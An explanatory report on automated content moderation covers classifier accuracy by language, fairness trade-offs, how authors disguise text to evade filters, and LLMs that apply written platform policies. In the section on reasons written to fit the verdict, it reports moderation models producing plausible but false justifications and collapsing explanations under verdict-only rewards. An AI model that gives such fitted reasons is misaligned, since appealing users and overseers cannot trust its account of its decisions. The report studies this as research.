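The best model for each language averaged 23.1% on the five European languages, compared with 9.3% on Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. But the best French model scored 37.7%, while the best English model scored only 10.1%, slightly below the best Arabic model, even though English has by far the most training data. Models did better where the groups people actually attacked matched those covered by existing datasets. The amount of labelled data had no significant effect.

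HateDay's definition of hate may partly explain this. It includes attacks on political groups, such as "Greens are vermin", and these attacks made up as much as 66% of the hate in German. A classifier trained to detect attacks based on race or religion would not necessarily flag them.

Differences within English were also large. On Nigerian tweets, a classifier made for Nigeria scored 30.9% and Perspective 8.6%. Local training probably helped, but the Nigerian classifier also had an advantage because HateDay's definition of hate was partly based on the one it used.

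Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, enlarged the sample to 540,000 tweets and applied Twitter's own rule. They also tested GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones. It caught a large share of the hateful tweets only by flagging many more that weren't hateful. Performance was again especially poor for non-European languages.

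Human reviewers can make up for some of these errors if a classifier chooses which tweets they see first. In a simulation, roughly 1,000 moderators could prevent much of users' exposure to hate in German, but Arabic needed at least ten times as many. With the number of moderators Twitter reported, Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese would have been practically unmoderated. Twitter's actual removal rates didn't detectably differ by language, perhaps because it removed so little hate in any of them. About 80% of the hateful tweets were still online five months later.

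### Covering a language and moderating it well

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that its newer AI systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas its earlier systems covered around 80 languages. This could be an improvement for people whose languages Meta had neglected. During anti-Muslim violence in Sri Lanka in 2018, Facebook had only two people to review posts in Sinhala, according to APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*. But Meta gave no accuracy figures by language, so the announcement doesn't show how well the systems moderate each one. The 98% figure also counts people rather than languages, so it presumably includes someone who speaks both Twi and English even if the systems don't work in Twi.

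Independent tests show how much quality can vary between languages. *AfriHate* (2025) contains posts in 15 African languages, which native speakers labelled as hateful, abusive or neutral. GPT-4o averaged an F1 score of 62 out of 100 without examples and 71 with twenty. A smaller multilingual model trained on the labels reached 78. Newer LLMs may have narrowed this gap, but the result suggests that a few thousand good local labels can help more than a larger model.

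An average can also hide very poor results in particular languages. *AfroXLMR-Social* (2025) used the same collection to test a model given extra training on social media text. The model scored 91 for Swahili but only 48 for Twi and 46 for Algerian Arabic. The extra training raised the score for Yoruba from 53 to 78 but left the score for Somali almost unchanged.

The DSA should make some of these differences visible, because it requires platforms to break down their accuracy figures by official EU language and include precision and recall, according to *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026). *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) found that many platforms have failed to give the figures by language. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages, but these do not include Arabic, Turkish or Twi.

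### What the remedies cost

Balancing the training data takes little work if engineers know which words cause errors and can find harmless texts that contain them. Dixon and colleagues used a hand-made list of 51 terms, and error rates remained uneven even for those. Balancing also can't correct wrong labels. If raters call harmless African American English offensive, collecting more of their labels repeats the mistake. The platform needs raters who know the dialect, and they may be harder to find and more expensive.

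Testing each group separately reveals problems that overall scores hide, but the test must also compare groups with one another. Dixon and colleagues illustrated this with an imaginary classifier that gave higher scores to all comments containing the word "short". Within each group of comments, it ranked toxic ones above acceptable ones 93% of the time. When they pooled the groups, the figure fell to 79%, because acceptable comments with "short" scored higher than toxic comments without it. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) introduced measures that compare groups' scores without depending on one threshold, and a large set of real comments labelled by the identities they mention.

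Labelling is most of the work in testing a filter on separate groups, since abuse is rare and each group needs its own sample. HateDay's 20,000 Kenyan tweets included only 31 hateful ones. If a filter caught 20 of them, its measured recall would be 65%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 47% to 79%. Testing by users' race or religion also requires the platform to collect or guess private information.

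A platform can also set a separate threshold for each group. If a classifier scores every comment in one dialect 0.1 too high, raising the threshold for that dialect from 0.8 to 0.9 corrects the error exactly. But if the classifier can't tell abuse from friendly talk in the dialect, a higher threshold lets more abuse through, and the targets may be other speakers of the dialect. People could also imitate the dialect to get more lenient treatment. Separate thresholds for languages are easier to defend, because a platform can usually identify the language without guessing anything about the writer.

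### Equal precision or equal error rates

Even with good data and separate thresholds, a platform usually can't make every measure equal across groups. Suppose 10% of group A's comments are abusive and 2% of group B's are, and the filter classifies 10,000 comments from each. The last two columns show two ways of treating group B.

| | Group A | Group B, with A's error rates | Group B, with A's precision |
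|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive comments removed | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Acceptable comments removed | 90 of 9,000 (1%) | 98 of 9,800 (1%) | 18 of 9,800 (0.18%) |
| Precision | 90% | 62% | 90% |

If a filter has the same error rates for both groups, 38% of the removals in group B are mistakes, compared with 10% in group A. If it instead has the same precision for both groups, an acceptable comment from group A is more than five times as likely to be removed as one from group B.

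The reason is clear if the precision formula is written as odds, with *π* for prevalence, *R* for recall and *F* for the false-positive rate:

precision / (1 − precision) = (*π* / (1 − *π*)) × (*R* / *F*).

If *R* and *F* are the same for both groups but *π* differs, precision must differ too, unless the filter never removes an acceptable comment or never catches an abusive one. A platform could equalise precision and the false-positive rate by letting recall differ, but here recall would have to be more than five times as high in group B as in group A.

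Equal false-positive rates seem fairer to people who follow the rules, because their risk of losing a comment then doesn't depend on how much abuse others in their group post. Equal precision is more useful to a moderator who wants flags to be equally reliable in both groups.

The measured prevalence of abuse may also be wrong. If raters label too many comments in a dialect as offensive, the dialect appears to contain more abuse than it does. A platform that aims for equal precision would then remove more acceptable comments by speakers of that dialect, and its own figures would seem to justify the removals.

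## Evasion: when authors adapt to the filter

Most tests of filters use texts written without a particular filter in mind. Once a platform switches a filter on, people notice which posts disappear and some of them start to write differently, so the filter's own decisions help to shape the texts it later has to classify. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) distinguished this adaptation from ordinary changes in language. New slang would appear without any filter, but spammers put punctuation inside a suspicious word to get it past one.

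People can adapt in the same way whenever they know how a program will judge them. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that selects pupils by the number of books in their homes, which tends to correlate with good results. Parents who found out could fill the attic with unread books.

### When it pays to change a post

Both papers treat filtering as a game between the filter's designer and the authors. Let *g* be what an author gains if a post gets through, and *c*(*x*, *x*′) the cost of changing post *x* into version *x*′. The author looks for the cheapest version that the filter lets through, and uses it if

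min *c*(*x*, *x*′) < *g*.

Evading a filter takes effort and can also defeat the purpose of the message. A spammer who removes the link from an advertisement may get it past the filter, but the advertisement won't sell anything without the link.

Suppose a spammer earns €2 from each post that stays up. One filter judges posts by their wording, and to get through, the spammer has to reword four phrases, at 10 cents each in effort and lost customers. That leaves a profit of €1.60 per post. Another filter accepts links only from accounts with a year of ordinary activity. Such an account costs the spammer €30, and the platform closes it after ten spam posts, so the spammer loses €1 on each post.

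| | Filter that relies on wording | Filter that relies on account history |
|---|---|---|
| What the spammer needs | four reworded phrases | a year-old account |
| Cost per post | 4 × €0.10 = €0.40 | €30 / 10 = €3.00 |
| Gain per post | €2.00 | €2.00 |
| Profit per post | €1.60 | −€1.00 |
| Best choice | adapt | give up |

The second filter works only if the platform closes spam accounts quickly. If an account could make 20 posts before the platform noticed it, the spammer's cost would fall to €1.50 per post and spamming would be profitable again.

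A filter that requires a long account history would do little against abuse. Someone who wants to insult a neighbour may already have a ten-year-old account and so meet the requirement with no extra effort. Signals that are hard to acquire therefore protect a platform mainly against people who need many accounts.

### Filters that expect to be gamed

Dalvi and colleagues tested their model on 2,412 legitimate emails and 481 spam emails. Their filter was naive Bayes, a simple classifier that adds up the evidence from each word. In one simulation, spammers could add as many as 20 harmless words to a message.

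| | Spam missed (of 481) | Legitimate emails flagged (of 2,412) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, unchanged spam | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary filter, adapted spam | 481 | 2 |
| Filter that expects adaptation, adapted spam | 93 | 0 |

The improved filter added up the probabilities of the spam messages that a spammer would have turned into the one it received. It also rated messages that looked like undisguised spam as less likely to be spam, because a spammer would have disguised them. This probably explains why its two false positives disappeared.

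The recovery was less complete when spammers could replace words with synonyms, with the ordinary filter missing 408 spam emails and the improved one 164. Even that result is optimistic, because the filter was given the exact burden each change placed on the spammers, and they didn't know it was designed to account for their adapting.

When Dalvi and colleagues ran the game for many rounds, the version with added words never stabilized. Spammers added innocent-looking words until the filter learned to associate them with spam, then switched to others. When the first words began to look innocent again, the spammers went back to them.

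Hardt and colleagues worked with 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assigned a cost to changing each of 15 features. Adding words or posting more reviews had a low cost (0.1 per unit), while gaining followers had a high cost (1). Removing web addresses and phone numbers also had a high cost, because spammers need them to make money. A classifier that took these costs into account beat a standard one even when the simulated spammers adapted only a little. The costs were rough guesses, but the advantage remained when the assumed costs differed from the true ones.

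Only spammers could change their messages in the emails experiment, but everyone can adapt in Hardt and colleagues' game, so keeping spammers out can create work for honest users. Suppose that honest users have at least 100 followers, spammers have at most 60, and anyone is willing to get up to 50 more. If the filter requires 100 followers, some spammers will get in. If it requires 150, no spammer can get in, but an honest user with 110 followers has to find another 40.

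Setting a stricter threshold works well when the costs of evasion have a simple structure, such as a fixed price per follower. For arbitrary costs, Hardt and colleagues proved that even getting close to the best filter is computationally intractable, unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this result to finding a filter that no small change would improve, under a similar assumption. Designers can still build useful filters despite these limits.

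### How far disguises reduce detection

Authors can change a word's spelling, replace it with a code word, or move the message into an image. They often switch between these methods. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes users who invent new terms when old ones are banned, and who also communicate through pictures and sound. According to *ToxiCloakCN* (2024), heavy keyword censorship in China encouraged people to replace words with emoji or similar-sounding words.

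A disguise also has a cost in readers. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, describe the author's aim as maximising

*U* × (1 − *D*),

where *U* is the share of readers who understand the message and *D* is the probability that the filter detects it. Suppose everyone understands the plain message but the filter catches it 90% of the time. The product is 0.10. With a light disguise that 80% of readers understand and the filter catches 40% of the time, it rises to 0.48. A heavy disguise might reduce detection to 5%, but if only 20% of readers understand it, the product falls to 0.19. A community with its own vocabulary can use heavier disguises, because its members still understand them.

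Older filters performed poorly on text with altered spelling. *Combating Toxic Language* (2025), a review, cites a 2019 finding that changing individual characters cut a BERT-based detector's recall by more than half in some cases. According to *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also did worse on misspelled text, but they were more robust than smaller models on general language tasks.

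Chinese offers more ways to disguise a word, since writers can use either the sound or the shape of its characters. In *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested nine LLMs on about 20,000 disguised toxic sentences, after discarding those that people found hard to read. OpenAI's o3-mini detected 92% of the undisguised sentences and 70% of the disguised ones, but only 49% of those with the most effective type of disguise. Qwen-turbo, a Chinese model, detected 91% of the undisguised sentences and 86% of the disguised ones.

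Fillies and colleagues tested seven LLMs on 20 false statements about COVID-19, disguising up to five words in each. Familiar respellings made little difference, and six of the seven models still flagged most of the statements when five words were respelled. Code words were much more effective, and replacing roughly two to four words was enough to make the models miss most statements. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, among the newest models tested, failed after the fewest replacements.

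That doesn't necessarily make them worse at recognising codes. The researchers told the models to judge each statement without adding assumptions, which may have discouraged them from guessing at a hidden meaning. The code words were also hard to decode. When the same models were asked to recover the original words, most failed after about one substitution. LLMs stood in for human readers, so we can't tell from the study how many people would have understood the messages.

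Codes that people actually use may be easier for people to read and harder for machines. For *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, Wan, Li and Huang (2026) collected 900 Chinese Google Maps reviews in which customers hid part of their meaning, often a complaint. The title comes from a pun. The Chinese for "not tasty", said quickly, sounds like two characters that literally mean "newspaper eat", so a restaurant owner who relies on machine translation sees nonsense.

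GPT-5-mini detected 80% of the coded reviews, and 69% of the reviews it flagged were coded, a measure called precision. Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 92%, with a precision of 67%. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller and older model, detected 68%, with a precision of 35%. But codes are rare in ordinary reviews. Wan and colleagues found them in 19 of 5,391 restaurant reviews, and at that rate most flags from even the better models would probably be wrong.

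The results so far suggest that LLMs can handle most familiar respellings in English, but that new code words remain difficult because their form gives no clue to their hidden meaning. The newest models in these studies came out in late 2025, and later models may do better.

### Algospeak

People who don't intend to break the rules also disguise words. On TikTok and other platforms, users write "seggs" for "sex" and "unalive" for "kill" or "suicide", a vocabulary known as algospeak. Ordinary slang can keep outsiders from following a conversation, but Fillies and colleagues point out that algospeak is meant to evade automated filters while remaining clear to as many people as possible.

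Many people use algospeak to discuss permitted subjects because they fear wrongful removal. The anthropologist Kendra Calhoun, interviewed by Illinois News Bureau, calls the practice "linguistic self-censorship". Her research with Alexia Fawcett found that TikTok sometimes deletes or suppresses posts that mention suicide, race, gender or sexuality. Calhoun argues that this most affects people who are already marginalised. *Black Content Creators' Responses and Resistance Strategies on TikTok* (2023) describes Black creators using algospeak to get round moderation that threatens their income.

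Honest authors face the same economics as spammers. Suppose a video about suicide prevention should earn its maker €200, and she thinks using the word "suicide" carries a 5% risk of suppression. Her expected loss from using it is €10. Writing "unalive" instead takes her almost no effort, so the substitution makes sense even if the true risk is only 1%. Honest authors may therefore change their language even when the filter rarely makes mistakes or doesn't exist.

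Harmless authors who avoid a sensitive word can make the filter worse. Suppose 1,000 posts contain the word and 100 of them are abusive. If half of the 900 harmless posts used a substitute instead, the abusive share of posts with the original word would rise from 10% to 18%. A classifier trained on the new posts would treat the word as stronger evidence of abuse, much as Jigsaw's early model did with "gay". That would give the remaining harmless authors more reason to avoid the word.

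Platforms come to filter the substitutes too. Daniel Klug, who co-wrote one of the first academic studies of algospeak, says in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* that "the platform learns" and people move on to new codes, images or gestures. When a platform blocks a substitute because some people use it for abuse, it also blocks posts from people who adopted it to avoid a wrongful removal.

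### Undoing the disguise

The most direct defence is normalisation, which converts disguised text to a standard form before the classifier scores it. The software might turn digits back into letters or convert Chinese characters into their pronunciation. For *Lost in Pronunciation* (2025), Guo, He and colleagues collected 500 real offensive posts from the Chinese platform RedNote that were disguised with sound-alike words. Prompting models to consider the pronunciation recovered much of the accuracy lost to the disguises.

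Normalisation can also erase differences in meaning. In Mandarin, "beat someone" and "grown-up" are both *da ren* when written in Latin letters without tone marks. A filter that keeps only these letters can't distinguish a threat from a remark about adults unless the rest of the sentence makes the meaning clear.

Dialects also cause mistakes, because regional spellings can look like deliberate disguises. Wan and colleagues' annotators, for example, first mistook a Beijing expression for a code. A filter that "corrects" such spellings could add to the errors that dialect speakers already face. Platforms also need software to extract text from images, which takes more computing and can misread the words.

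### Retraining

Engineers can also train the classifier on disguised examples. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this with a multilingual classifier in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

| Training texts | F1 on plain text | F1 on disguised text |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 95 | 54 |
| Disguised | 96 | 90 |

The classifier got much better at detecting disguised toxicity without getting worse on plain text. But the same set of rules generated the disguises for both training and testing, so the result doesn't show how well the classifier would detect new kinds of disguise.

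Retraining a filter on too few examples can make it flag far more harmless text. Yang and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on ten examples, which raised its detection rate above 95% for each of three types of disguise. But the share of harmless sentences it misclassified as toxic rose from 3% to 31%. At that rate, on a forum where one comment in 200 is abusive, the model would flag about 6,100 harmless comments for every 100 abusive ones posted.

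The model had apparently learned to associate odd-looking text with toxicity without learning what the text meant. It flagged an admiring comment about someone who ran five kilometres a day, partly because the writer had used emoji in place of words. Lee and colleagues may have avoided this problem by training on disguised versions of both harmless and toxic sentences.

Putting ten examples of each disguise in GPT-4o-mini's instructions was safer. Detection rose to between 87% and 92%, and the model flagged only 4% of harmless sentences. But people who checked its explanations found that it had often misread the disguised words.

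Every update also requires new labels from people who understand the current codes. Labeling is harder when a cultural event changes the meaning of a harmless-looking image or phrase, as happens with content that promotes eating disorders. If retraining takes a month and a new code spreads in a week, the filter will be out of date most of the time.

### Behaviour signals and secrecy

Platforms can rely less on wording and more on signals that are hard to fake. Facebook's Deep Entity Classification, for example, judged accounts by their connections. This approach disadvantages honest people who lack those signals, such as newcomers with few friends, and reduces everyone's privacy.

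Secrecy also makes evasion harder by making it more difficult to work out which change will succeed. Platforms argue that spammers and scammers would exploit their criteria if they revealed them. EFF, an American digital-rights organisation, finds this argument weak. In computer security, engineers aim for systems that remain safe even when an attacker knows how they work.

The comparison with a lock is limited because a text filter has no key. A well-designed lock can be public as long as its owner keeps the key secret, but anyone with a copy of the classifier could privately try different wordings until one scored below the threshold. Hardt and colleagues consider secrecy an unreliable defence, because information leaks and outsiders can learn from the filter's decisions, but they accept that some classifiers may not work well without it.

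Explaining decisions can help people evade a filter, but a platform can give useful reasons without publishing everything about how its filter works. Take the comment "Shut up, you pathetic liar", which scored 0.82 in the earlier example, against a threshold of 0.8. The platform could tell the author that the comment broke the rule against insults and point to the words "pathetic liar". Both facts would help an honest author appeal or rewrite the comment. The score and the threshold would add little for that author, but an evader could infer from them that a very small change might be enough.

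An author who receives even a plain removal notice learns that the filter caught that version. Instagram's 2017 filter avoided this by leaving hidden comments visible to their authors. EFF describes creators who, lacking official explanations, keep shared lists of hundreds of words they believe TikTok penalises.

Secrecy may also hurt these creators more than it hurts professional spammers. A spammer with 500 disposable accounts can lose a few while finding out what the filter allows, but a creator with one account risks their income each time they test a word.

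## Language models that read the written rules

A policy-reading model is an LLM that takes a platform's written rule and a post as input and outputs whether the post breaks the rule. The platform can change what the model enforces by editing the text of the rule. An ordinary classifier learns the rule only from labeled comments, so when the rule changes, raters have to label comments again. If retraining takes a month, much of it spent on labeling, and a new code word spreads in a week, the classifier is usually out of date.

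Suppose a football forum bans insults against other members. "Our goalkeeper is a donkey" stays up, because the goalkeeper isn't a member. After some complaints, the moderators add "or players" to the rule, and the model applies the new wording to the next comment. The moderators still need some labelled comments to check that the model interprets the rule as they do. For example, if someone calls a referee a donkey, the model will give an answer even though the rule doesn't mention referees.

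A platform can respond to code words in the same way. CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, describes an Instagram video that celebrated the Holocaust and used a juice-box emoji to mean Jews, because "juice" sounds like "Jews". An engineer could add a sentence about the emoji to the model's instructions the same day. That sentence might also make the model flag parents' posts about packed lunches, so it would need testing too.

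### Meta's experiments

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, describe how researchers at Meta trained such models. Each prompt joins an instruction, the policy and the content. The content can include the account's name, biography, country, number of followers and recent posts, so the model gets some of the context that a filter for single comments lacks. The model works through the policy step by step and returns its reasoning, a verdict and a probability *p* that the content breaks the policy. The platform acts if

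*p* ≥ *τ*,

where *τ* is a threshold that engineers choose using a separate set of labelled examples. The trade-off between precision and recall is therefore the same as for an older classifier.

The team tested the method on three real moderation tasks, which the paper identifies only by number. The tasks could involve images as well as text. The team used small, openly available models from the Chinese Qwen family, with 7 or 8 billion adjustable weights.

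The team compared two ways of training them. In supervised training, the model learns to reproduce the correct answers in labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, it writes several answers to the same prompt, a program gives each answer a reward, and training makes the better answers more likely. The program compares each reward *R* with the others in its group:

advantage = (*R* − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

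Suppose the model answers four times about one post, and each answer scores 1 if its verdict is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If three answers are correct, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about 0.58 and the wrong one has about −1.73, so training pushes the model away from the wrong answer. If all four answers are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that post.

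With a few hundred labeled examples, reinforcement learning often matched or beat supervised training with tens of thousands. That saves Meta a lot of labeling work. Its policy staff first label a few hundred examples, then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers. Those reviewers produce only a few hundred labels a week, and many need several rounds of correction.

On one task the team reduced the number further by having an untrained model answer each of 677 examples six times and keeping only the 61 on which its answers disagreed. Training on those 61 gave an F1 score of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for all 677. Liu and colleagues estimate that this was about 100 times as efficient as supervised training. The formula above suggests that it worked because the model learns from a post only if its answers differ. Engineers can detect disagreement without knowing the right answer, so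 they could find such posts first and ask experts to label only those. This reduces the labelling needed for training, but a platform still needs a large labelled sample to measure precision for a rare kind of abuse.

The method seems to have made the models more consistent rather than more knowledgeable. On one task, supervised training alone produced a correct answer 72% of the time, and adding reinforcement learning raised this to 82%. Liu and colleagues think the gain came mainly from better selection among answers the model could already produce. If they are right, this training would do little to help a model understand a code word it has never seen explained.

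### Reasons written to fit the verdict

When the team rewarded only correct verdicts, training did nothing to preserve the models' explanations, which shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. Some ended up almost empty, followed by "true" or "false".

The shorter explanations also made the models look more reliable than they were. Another LLM, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked the explanations for false statements about the policy and found fewer as training went on. But shorter explanations contain fewer statements overall, and Liu and colleagues concluded that the models' grasp of the policy had not improved.

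Starting with supervised training kept the explanations well organised but led to more factual errors. The models wrote plausible reasons for the expected verdict, even when the policy didn't contain them. Suppose a model removes "Belgians are cockroaches" because it is "a threat of violence". The removal is correct under a rule against dehumanising people, so the wrong reason doesn't affect the model's accuracy. But a user who appeals would be arguing against a reason unrelated to that rule. Software can't check an argument about a moderation policy the way it can check whether a computer program runs.

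To fix this, the team gave equal weight to rewards for the verdict, the format, a suitable length and the quality of the reasoning. An LLM or a person judged the reasoning against a list of criteria based on the policy. The table shows the results on one task.

| Model | Rewards | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | verdict and format | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Qwen 3 | all four | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
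| Qwen 2.5 | verdict and format | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Qwen 2.5 | all four | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

Rewarding better reasoning seems to have improved the verdicts too, although the margins of error overlap. Still, nearly half of the posts that the best version flagged were acceptable. The experiment with 61 examples used the same Qwen 3 model on the same task and reached 0.88, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Training settings may be part of the reason, since increasing the number of answers processed before each update from 128 to 2,048 raised recall at 90% precision from 0.18 to 0.85 on this task.

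Liu and colleagues describe their method as a way to surpass average human performance and approach that of experts. They report no human scores on the three tasks, so readers can't check how close the models came to expert performance.

### Scores bunched near 0 and 1

A model that reasons before answering also produces less useful probabilities, because the reasoning usually contains the conclusion before the model gives its verdict. If the reasoning ends with "This breaks the rule", the model is almost certain to answer "true", however doubtful the case was at the start. Most scores are therefore close to 0 or 1, so moving the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 changes very little, and the platform can't easily pick out doubtful posts for human review.

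The team's first repair was to run the model several times and average the scores. In symbols, the probability of a violation *y* given the prompt *q* is

P(*y* | *q*) = Σ P(*y* | *r*, *q*) × P(*r* | *q*),

where the sum covers every line of reasoning *r* that the model might produce. A few random runs give an estimate. Suppose the model considers the joke "I'll kill you if you tell me how it ends!" four times. Three times it reasons that the words are a threat and gives a score of 0.98, and once it recognises the joke and gives 0.02. The average is 0.74. With a threshold of 0.8, any of the first three runs alone would have removed the joke, but the average leaves it up or sends it to a reviewer.

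The benefit was small. On one task, averaging several runs raised recall at 90% precision by 0.03 to 0.05, and using more than four runs brought no further improvement. Averaging can't help much if the model makes the same mistake every time.

Having the model answer in steps worked much better on another task. It gave a first verdict, answered specific questions such as whether the post contained a web address, and then gave a final verdict. At 90% precision, this method caught 59% of violations, compared with 5% for the same model without the extra steps.

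### Why cheap filters still come first

If people publish 200 billion pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram in three months, that is more than 25,000 every second. Liu and colleagues' system processed 4,600 tokens (words or parts of words) a second on each graphics processor during training. If an LLM ran at that speed and needed 2,000 tokens for the rule, the post and its reasoning, checking everything once against one rule would keep almost 11,000 processors busy all the time. A system that only had to answer, without training, would probably run faster, but a longer policy, a larger model or four runs per post would require more processors.

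Meta could perhaps afford this, but almost all of the posts checked would be acceptable. A cheaper design uses a fast classifier with a low threshold to select posts for the LLM. Suppose 100 of 20,000 comments are abusive. The classifier passes on 1,000 comments, including 90 of the abusive ones, and the LLM catches 90% of those 90. The LLM checks 95% fewer comments, and the platform catches 81 abusive comments instead of the 90 it might have caught if the LLM had checked everything.

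The comments lost this way are likely to be the ones an LLM would have helped with most. "I know which bus you take home" scored only 0.12 in the earlier example because it contains no hostile word. A classifier that passed on only comments scoring above 0.3 would not send it to the LLM, even if the LLM could have used the quarrel in the thread to recognise the threat. The comment would then be checked only if the target reported it.

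LLMs can also screen posts between the classifier and human review. In 2025 Meta was using them to remove acceptable posts from reviewers' queues, according to EMARKETER. This is a fairly cautious first use, because a mistake leaves a bad post up instead of deleting a good one.

### Tests outside Meta

Smaller platforms can also run models that read written policies. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that anyone can download and use to classify text under a policy they supply. A platform that runs such a model on its own computers doesn't have to send users' private messages to an outside company.

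*Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (Chou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested seven general-purpose LLMs on posts from the social network Bluesky. Three were downloadable and could each run on a single consumer graphics card, including gpt-oss-20b, on which OpenAI based the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard. The other four, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were available only through their makers' services. Newer models have since replaced most of these.

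The models received Bluesky's own definitions, which are very short. Rudeness, for example, includes "crude language and disrespectful comments, without constructive purpose". To test this rule, the researchers used 520 posts that Bluesky had labelled rude and 786 random posts without labels, and two researchers judged every post. Bluesky had added most labels at least a day after the post appeared, which suggested that people had made the decisions.

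The LLMs agreed with Bluesky's rudeness labels on 84% to 91% of posts. The human judges agreed with one another on 83% to 92%, so the LLMs had little room to do better. The downloadable models did about as well as the others. An earlier study found that Llama 2, a downloadable model from 2023, got only 63% right on a similar task.

When all the humans agreed on a post, the models caught 95% to 98% of the rude posts and correctly passed 91% to 96% of the rest. For threats and intolerance, they hardly ever flagged an acceptable post but missed more violations, so the same models were too strict about rudeness and too lenient about the other two categories.

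These results look less impressive at the rate rude posts actually occur on Bluesky. The test posts came from a set of 4.3 million English text posts, of which Bluesky had labelled just 26 rude. There were surely more, but a model that correctly passed 96% of acceptable posts would wrongly flag about 170,000 of the 4.3 million, far too many to delete automatically. The test also left out replies, so it provides little evidence of how well the models use the context of a conversation.

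### Written rules and past decisions

Human moderators learn a rule partly from earlier cases. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) measured how much such cases help two fast models, Jev and Laya. Like an LLM, these models accept written instructions, but they return a choice or a probability without writing out any reasoning, which could make them suitable for checking posts in bulk.

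For each new post, the researchers used embeddings to find the five most similar posts that moderators had already judged. They tested the models first with the written rules alone, and also with the rules plus these past decisions. An answer counted as correct only if the model named the rule that the post broke, or recognised that the post broke none. The table gives Jev's results.

| Test | Correct with written rules (%) | Correct with rules and past decisions (%) |
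|---|---|---|
| Facebook's hate speech policy, 41 rules | 29.4 | 51.6 |
| Six large Reddit communities | 52.7 | 65.1 |
| Test set from many Reddit communities | 48.4 | 53.6 |

With Facebook's rules alone, Jev flagged 98% of the violating sentences but usually chose the wrong rule. Adding five similar past decisions corrected many of those choices. When the researchers kept the past decisions but removed the written policy and replaced the rules' names with arbitrary codes, Jev got 52.5% right, slightly more than with both the policy and the decisions.

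Laya did much worse. With the written policy, it flagged every violating sentence but got the outcome right only 6% of the time. Past decisions raised that to 16%.

The Reddit tests were also hard for slower models. Half of the comments broke no rule, so a program that always answered "no rule broken" would score 50%. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering, scored 55.0% from the comment alone and at most 57.7% with more context. It is no longer among the strongest models, but its scores are a reason not to assume that a model can apply any rule it can read. Volunteer moderators may also interpret their rules in ways that the wording doesn't reveal.

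Relying on past decisions brings back some of the problem that written rules were meant to solve. If Meta stops banning an expression, its records will still contain many decisions to remove posts that used it. A model that relies on similar cases may keep enforcing the old rule until someone removes those cases. It can also repeat old mistakes, and it has no earlier cases to use for a new kind of abuse.

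Jev's confidence helped show which posts needed human review. On another collection of Bluesky posts, which moderators had marked safe or unsafe, Jev was right 86.7% of the time. When its confidence was at least 0.8, as it was for 72% of the posts, it was right 94.3% of the time. A platform could automate those decisions and send the rest to reviewers. On the wider Reddit test, even the confident answers were right only 68% of the time, so the same threshold would be a poor guide there.

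### Meta's rollout

Meta claimed good results from LLMs before its researchers published their paper. In May 2025, it said LLMs had begun to outperform people "for select policy areas", according to the American public radio station WYSU (2025). In March 2026, Meta announced a much wider change. It referred only to "more advanced AI systems", but Bloomberg Law reported that the new tools were built on LLMs.

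Meta reported that in early tests the systems found 5,000 attempts a day to trick people into giving up their login details that no review team had caught. They also caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as reviewers did, with an error rate more than 60% lower. Meta also said the systems helped cut user reports about the most impersonated celebrities by over 80%, and views of scam ads and other serious violations by 7%.

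These improvements are useful, but none concerns insults, harassment or hate speech, so they don't show that the same systems can tell a threat from a joke. Scams and impersonation leave evidence outside the text. In one of Meta's examples, the system identified a fake shop from a real logo, unusually low prices and a suspicious address.

Meta later credited LLMs with a drop in the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook, from 0.10–0.11% of views at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta was also starting to measure prevalence with AI, so some of the drop may come from the change in measurement.

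In March, Meta expected to introduce the systems "over the next few years". But on 25 June, the *Financial Times* reported that LLMs had already replaced about half of all requests for human review, and that the savings could reach billions of dollars a year.

Accounts of the *Financial Times* story differ on when this happened. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates it to 2025. A Chinese summary from the day of the story, 凤凰网's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), dates it to 2026, which fits better with the March announcement. The summaries agree that Meta planned to go further by the end of 2026, with LLMs taking over about 90% or more of human reviews for some types of content. One headline described the plan more broadly, as replacing 90% of all reviewers.

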